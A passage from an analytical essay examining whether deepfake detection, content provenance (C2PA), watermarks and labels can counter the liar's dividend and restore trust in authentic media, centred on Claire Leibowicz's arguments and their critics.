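Charlie Beckett, the media professor who shared the VivaTech stage with Leibowicz, thought that concern about fakes focused on the wrong cause. He argued that people trust the outlets they already agree with. If so, a voter who wants to dismiss a damaging recording will find a reason whether or not deepfakes exist. In the video on Dailymotion, Beckett blamed politicians, corporations and conspiracy theorists for false information, and worried most about populist politicians and conspiracy theorists reinforcing each other. Indian politics, he said, had been full of lies on WhatsApp without AI. He also said that China had the highest trust in its media and politicians, but he did not consider it a good model. If he is right, even an accurately measured fall in trust would not show that anything had gone wrong.

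Some of the evidence supports him. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020. One of the researchers, Christopher Lucas, said the results fitted a pattern in which people doubt scandals that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence. The German newspaper experiment also supports his view that trust surveys measure little, since stated trust fell while use of the newspaper rose.

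But partisanship does not explain everything. False denials of written scandals also won over some of the politician's opponents. The deepfake warning made people doubt the fictional essential-oils politician, whose party most of them could only guess. Knowing about fakes can make people more suspicious even without a partisan motive, at least in the minutes after a warning.

Leibowicz conceded a good deal in her reply. She called distrust "a very human problem" and agreed that relying too heavily on technical signals could distract people from its social causes. But she maintained that AI-generated content and recommendation algorithms can make those human problems worse, and that their complexity was no excuse for being passive. Her position is reasonable, and Beckett's examples do not refute it, since AI can worsen a problem that has political causes. It is also hard to test, because it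 would be true even if AI made the problem only slightly worse, and she had just said she was unsure how to measure the effect.

A fall in surveyed trust would not settle their disagreement, because trust was already low before ChatGPT could have had much influence. In the comparison groups of Schiff and colleagues' first two studies, in 2021, only 28% and 33% of participants said they trusted the media. In each of the two studies from November 2022, 23% did. Schellmann and colleagues trace the problem back to the early 2000s, when the internet and social media let people publish without editors and left audiences to judge who was credible. Gregory, who sees the damage from false denials first-hand, also warned against blaming AI for distrust that comes from polarisation and authoritarian politics.

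*Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons about generative AI, cites research showing that people encounter misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, although public concern about it is relatively high. If trust fell after a year of alarming news stories about deepfakes, the stories might be the cause even if few readers had seen a deepfake. Leibowicz's argument allows for this because it depends on awareness of deepfakes, but a survey would still have to separate the effect of the stories from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

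The usual survey question is also a crude measure of belief in authentic media. Both the American and the German teams asked participants whether they agreed with "I trust the media". Someone thinking of the Süddeutsche Zeitung might answer very differently from someone thinking of TikTok, which the newspaper's readers rated 0.26 out of 3. A person may think that journalists are biased and still believe their photographs.

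Chesney and Citron predict that a false denial will work better on an audience that has learned about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues varied the politician's reply, and Ternovski and colleagues varied what people had just read about deepfakes. A researcher could test the prediction more directly by varying both. Four groups would see the same authentic video of a politician, with or without a lesson on deepfakes beforehand and with or without a denial afterwards. If the denial helped the politician equally with and without the lesson, that would count against the prediction, even if the denial itself worked.

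## Why Leibowicz favours provenance, and whether it can restore trust

Leibowicz worked on detection before she began recommending provenance. The Facebook-funded Deepfake Detection Challenge offered $1,000,000 in prizes for software that could spot deepfake videos. According to Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, a committee that included Facebook, the BBC and WITNESS advised on the scoring and on access to the entries. Leibowicz (2020) announced the committee's conclusions in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Journalists and fact-checkers needed better detectors, but these had to be kept from the people making deceptive fakes. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes one proposed compromise, which was to give trusted groups the code at once and everyone else a copy six to twelve months later.

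The contest gave little reason to rely on detection alone. The entry that came first on Facebook's own test videos was right about 83% of the time, but on videos from real users it scored 57% and fell to 905th place. The best entry on the users' videos scored about 65%, when guessing would score 50%. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) add in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that a detector becomes easier to beat as more people get to use it. A forger with unlimited access can make tiny changes to a fake and resubmit it until one version passes, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average against a detector that is 99.9% accurate.

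They suggested sharing the strongest detectors with a few trusted organisations and offering weaker ones to vetted journalists and civil society groups, with a limit on how often each could use them. If a weaker detector could not settle an important case, the case could be passed up to a stronger one. They admitted this might leave people in poorer countries with little access.

For someone defending a real recording, the more serious limit was that detectors "cannot currently confirm the integrity of non-synthetic media". In *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz (2020) drew on workshops with around 40 journalists, human rights workers and technologists. They worried that newsrooms could damage the media's credibility if they used an unreliable detector's verdict to vouch for content. Participants did identify one clearly useful kind of explanation,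 a verified copy of the unmodified original. Leibowicz and her co-authors called this a strong argument for developing provenance, so her path from detection to provenance is documented.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The contest results are now out of date, and detectors for still images have become useful. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three open-source detectors on 2,000 images from an OpenAI generator and 2,000 real photographs. Two of them caught 85% and 79% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 16.8% and 5.5% of the photographs. The third caught only 7.5%. On a smaller sample, a commercial detector caught 84% and flagged none of the 200 photographs. When Ali required any two of five methods to agree, they caught 91.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 2% of the real ones. That would help a picture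 desk, but the real photographs dated from 2014 or earlier, and phones now process pictures much more heavily.

Detecting fake video is much harder. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the opening frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to create fake continuations. They measured how often seven conventional detectors ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Depending on the generator, the average was between 43.9% and 57.3%, about the same as guessing. AI models specially trained for the task caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Fit for Purpose?* summarises a test on political deepfakes in which no academic or government detector reached 75%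 on the same ranking measure, while paid tools did better but often accepted fakes as real.

### The Soros meme

In 2018 a meme on Facebook presented a photograph of a man in a Nazi uniform as the financier George Soros. Leibowicz explained in an article for Tablet magazine that the photograph was real but showed Oskar Gröning, a Nazi guard. Even a perfect detector of manipulated images would not have flagged it.

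At VivaTech, Leibowicz used the meme to show what provenance could do. If its maker had copied the picture from an Associated Press article and C2PA records had stayed attached to it, a Facebook user could have clicked on the meme, found the article and seen that the man was not Soros. The platform would not have had to decide what was true, which was much of the appeal for her, because platforms struggle to do this and many users do not trust them to.

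The example is optimistic because it requires the news agency to sign the picture, the meme-maker's software to keep the record, Facebook to display it, and the user to click. Anyone determined to smear Soros could take a screenshot instead. The meme also put a false caption on a real photograph, which is not the liar's dividend. The same Tablet article describes a closer case, in which a West German newspaper declared a genuine Holocaust photograph a forgery without altering it. The claim was not finally debunked until 1965. A signed record from the time could have answered the accusation much sooner, at least for readers who trusted the signer.

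In the Dailymotion recording, Leibowicz says that disclosure "will help with the liar's dividend", then moves on to the Partnership's Framework without explaining how. Disclosing synthetic media, which is most of what the Framework recommends, can expose a fake, but it gives the newspaper no new evidence that its photograph of the councillor is real. The newspaper could rebut the denial more directly with a record attached to the real photograph.

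The Partnership on AI's advice has moved in that direction. Its *Towards Responsible AI Content*, from late 2024, recommended giving audiences context about media "whether or not" AI had a part in it. In June 2025 Leibowicz and her colleague Christian Cardona wrote recommendations for the organisation that called for provenance on all types of content, "including authentic material". Both documents state the organisation's positions, though she co-wrote the second. It is reasonable to infer that her fear of general distrust led to the change, since a scheme that marks only synthetic media does little for people whose real media is in doubt.

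### When most real videos carry a record

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform receives 1,000 real videos and 100 fakes, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It flags 140 videos, of which 50 are real, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. Several detectors did no better than chance on the crisis videos. A detector that performed at that level and flagged the same 50 real videos would catch only about five of the fakes.

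Now suppose the platform uses provenance instead. At first, 10% of the real videos carry a record and none of the fakes do. A viewer can trust that the 100 signed videos are real. Of the 1,000 unsigned videos, 900 are real, so a missing record is no reason for suspicion. If half of the real videos carry records, 83% of the unsigned ones are still real. But at 95% adoption, only 50 real videos remain unsigned alongside the 100 fakes, so only a third of the unsigned videos are real.

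The people who filmed those last 50 videos may have old phones, or they may have turned the record off for their own safety, but a viewer would still be right to doubt their footage more than before. If a waiter had photographed the councillor with an old phone, the councillor could ask why the picture had no record, and the question would sound more reasonable as adoption rose. Provenance could therefore protect a newspaper with new cameras from false denials while making such denials more effective against an eyewitness whose footage has no record.

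Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025), in *Synthetic Media Policy*, warn that skilled people can exploit metadata and watermarks to make a synthetic image look authentic, or an authentic one look synthetic.

### Why labels might make people doubt real media

In her 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review, Leibowicz posed six questions about watermarks and other methods of disclosure. She asked whether people can tamper with a signal and whether it lasts equally well in different kinds of content. Invisible marks are much easier to damage in text than in images or sound, which she thought was probably why seven AI companies had promised the White House to mark only audiovisual material. She also asked whether the signals would protect the privacy of people who make content, and who would be able to read hidden signals. If everyone can read them, forgers may learn to defeat them, but if only large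 AI companies can, the public has to take those companies' word for what is synthetic.

The other two questions are whether visible labels help people understand what they are looking at, and whether labels on AI-generated content could reduce trust in real content. She called the second perhaps the thorniest of all.

Leibowicz worried that an "AI-generated" label describes only how a picture was made, while viewers mostly want to know whether it misleads them. An iPhone's portrait mode uses AI to blur the background. If a family portrait gets the same label as the fake picture of a burning Pentagon that briefly moved financial markets in May 2023, people may start to ignore the label or to suspect ordinary photographs. These two reactions extend Leibowicz's argument; she cited portrait mode as a case where companies were unsure whether to disclose AI. Labels could also make people too trusting.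 Goodman and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect" in which people assume that anything without a warning is accurate, which would make them more likely to believe an unlabelled fake.

Her own research gives some support to the worry. Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020), in *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms*, interviewed 15 Americans and ran a diary study with another 23. Many saw platforms' labels as paternalistic, biased and punitive. One participant in her research, a Republican, saw Twitter's "manipulated media" label on a video and thought it meant that outlets such as CNN and The New York Times were manipulating him. Twitter meant that someone had altered the video. His case is weak evidence that labels create distrust, because he is one man, the label was badly worded, and he seems to have read his existing opinion of the media into it.

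*Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (2021), which Leibowicz wrote with Saltz, Barari and others, is the larger and more useful survey. Of the 1,207 Americans surveyed, about half had come across a label or some other intervention against misinformation, and 40% believed that platforms checked most or all content. People who trusted institutions were more likely to support such measures. At VivaTech, probably recalling the same survey, Leibowicz said that around half of the participants thought labels were wrong half the time. A distrusted company therefore has trouble restoring trust with its own labels, however accurate they are. But the survey dealt with misinformation in general, before AI labels were common, and did not test whether a label changed anyone's belief in a real photograph.

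Meta then ran into this problem with the "Made with AI" label it announced in April 2024. Within months, photographers and other users were complaining that the label appeared on pictures with only trivial edits, such as an extended background. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and said it would take the amount of AI editing into account. Leibowicz argued that the amount of editing was still the wrong test, because changing a single word in the Biden clip to a profanity could badly mislead people. She thought Meta had probably detected the small edits through C2PA, whose adoption she praised. If so, the provenance records were correct, but the label still gave people the wrong impression. Provenance cannot fully avoid the problems of labels, because most people will see the records only through a label or icon.

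There is still little direct evidence on AI labels. In 2025 Goodman and colleagues found far fewer studies of them than of fact-checking labels, which tend to have only modest effects on the spread of disinformation. Leibowicz wrote in 2024 that the research was mixed, with some suggesting that descriptions of how someone made or edited a file, such as Content Credentials, can support trust. At a workshop that the Partnership held in March 2024 with NIST, the American standards agency, some industry participants said that most labels they had tested did more harm than good, "prompting distrust in accurate content". This is the closest support for her warning, and these companies can observe real users. The experiments in which a warning about deepfakes made people doubt real clips also support it, although a general warning is different from a label on one file. But outsiders cannot check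 the companies' unpublished tests, and companies that would have to apply the labels may be glad to find that they don't work, so her request that companies publish their results is sensible.

### Lost records, exposed witnesses and social causes

The most common objection to provenance is that people can remove it. They often do so unintentionally, because X strips C2PA metadata from uploaded images, and Ali found none in the 200 AI images he checked for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* adds that bad actors can remove the metadata on purpose, and concludes that C2PA will not solve online disinformation. Leibowicz answers that a partial defence is still worth having. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* argued that most people who make deceptive fakes depend on consumer apps, and that finding a signature the app deliberately added is far easier than guessing from the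 pixels whether something is fake. A hostile government could avoid such apps, but a school bully probably wouldn't. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona wrote that the existence of bad actors should not paralyse everyone else.

This answers the objection reasonably well for fakes. It is less convincing for authentic media, because a real photograph that loses its record when posted on X looks like any other unsigned image. Forged marks could do even more harm. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) warns that if people can make systems confidently tag authentic content as AI-generated, the public will lose all trust in watermarking. The councillor's allies could add an AI watermark to the photograph of the envelope and then claim it proves the photograph is fake. A signed record from the camera would be useful evidence against them, which is a good reason not to rely on watermarks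 alone.

Provenance records can also endanger people who film or take photographs. Leibowicz gave the example of a human rights defender who photographs abuses and whose file then identifies them to an authoritarian government. The risk alone might stop someone from filming. This concern has become more pressing as the technology has spread to phones. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*, reported a new privacy warning a week after Google said its Pixel 10 phones would support C2PA. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines the records as a new source of data that others can store and use.

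Leibowicz replied that developers should leave out identifying information that could put creators at risk, and that policymakers should give clearer guidance on how. Better design can reduce the conflict between protecting creators and proving that media is authentic, but can't remove it. A record can show that a camera took a picture without naming the photographer. But if a witness also hides the time and place, the record gives less information about the event, and a witness who removes the record entirely loses its protection against denial.

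Her fellow panellists at VivaTech had more basic doubts. Charlie Beckett welcomed anything that improved the quality of information, but feared that a universal marking scheme would raise hopes of eradicating disinformation and do damage when it failed to meet them. Sonja Solomun, the deputy director of a media and democracy centre at McGill University, was wary of a technical solution to a social and political problem. She had pointed out earlier that people share things they know to be false because they find them compelling or funny.

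Leibowicz offered the Soros meme partly as a reply to Beckett, who had said that one person's ideology may be another's conspiracy theory. Both people can still look up where a photograph came from. This fairly answers the worry about who decides what is true, but it does not address Solomun's point, because someone who shared the meme out of dislike for Soros might have had no interest in clicking on its history.

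### Community labels and trusted institutions

In her 2024 essay, Leibowicz took the social side of the problem more seriously. She argued that if people judge a label by who applied it, policymakers should look for labellers people already trust. She pointed to Community Notes on X, where more than 100,000 volunteers could add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if enough raters from different sides of politics agree with it. She also cited TrustNet, an MIT project whose browser extension lets people mark web content as accurate or inaccurate and see the judgments of sources they trust. Libraries and other civic institutions would teach people what they can and cannot learn from labels.

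Community Notes suits the Soros meme because a volunteer who recognised Gröning could say so without any signed record. It may work less well for a disputed recording of a politician, where agreement between opposing sides is hardest to get. TrustNet has the opposite weakness, because if Beckett is right that people trust those who agree with them, the councillor's supporters could follow sources that call the photograph fake. Leibowicz had warned at VivaTech that personalised chatbots could leave everyone in separate versions of reality, and personalised fact-checking carries some of the same risk. Neither system can establish that a photograph is authentic if the volunteers have no evidence, so both are better as supplements to provenance than as replacements for it.

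### The European rules

Part of this advice became relevant to law in August 2026, when a clause of the EU's AI Act came into force that requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), Anthropic responded by watermarking the text from its new models and attaching C2PA information to images. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* describes labelling rules that took effect the same summer for deepfakes and AI-generated content on matters of public interest. They exempt content that has had genuine human review or editorial control.

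The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. While officials were drafting it, Partnership on AI recommended combining watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprinting, which matches a file against a stored digest of the original, so that one method could back up another. The draft required only two methods. In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, the organisation also asked for a common icon that leads to more detailed information, research on how different groups understand it, and limits on public access to detectors, much as Leibowicz and her co-authors had proposed in 2021. It warned that labels people cannot interpret may "raise doubts about authentic content", and it regretted that a later draft had dropped a measure to build marks into AI models.

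Limiting visible labels to deepfakes and public-interest material fits the Partnership's 2025 advice to reserve prominent labels for high-risk content, and should mean that most family portraits don't need one. But the marking duty applies to AI output, so a photographer with a genuine picture still depends on camera makers, software companies and platforms choosing to create a provenance record and keep it attached.
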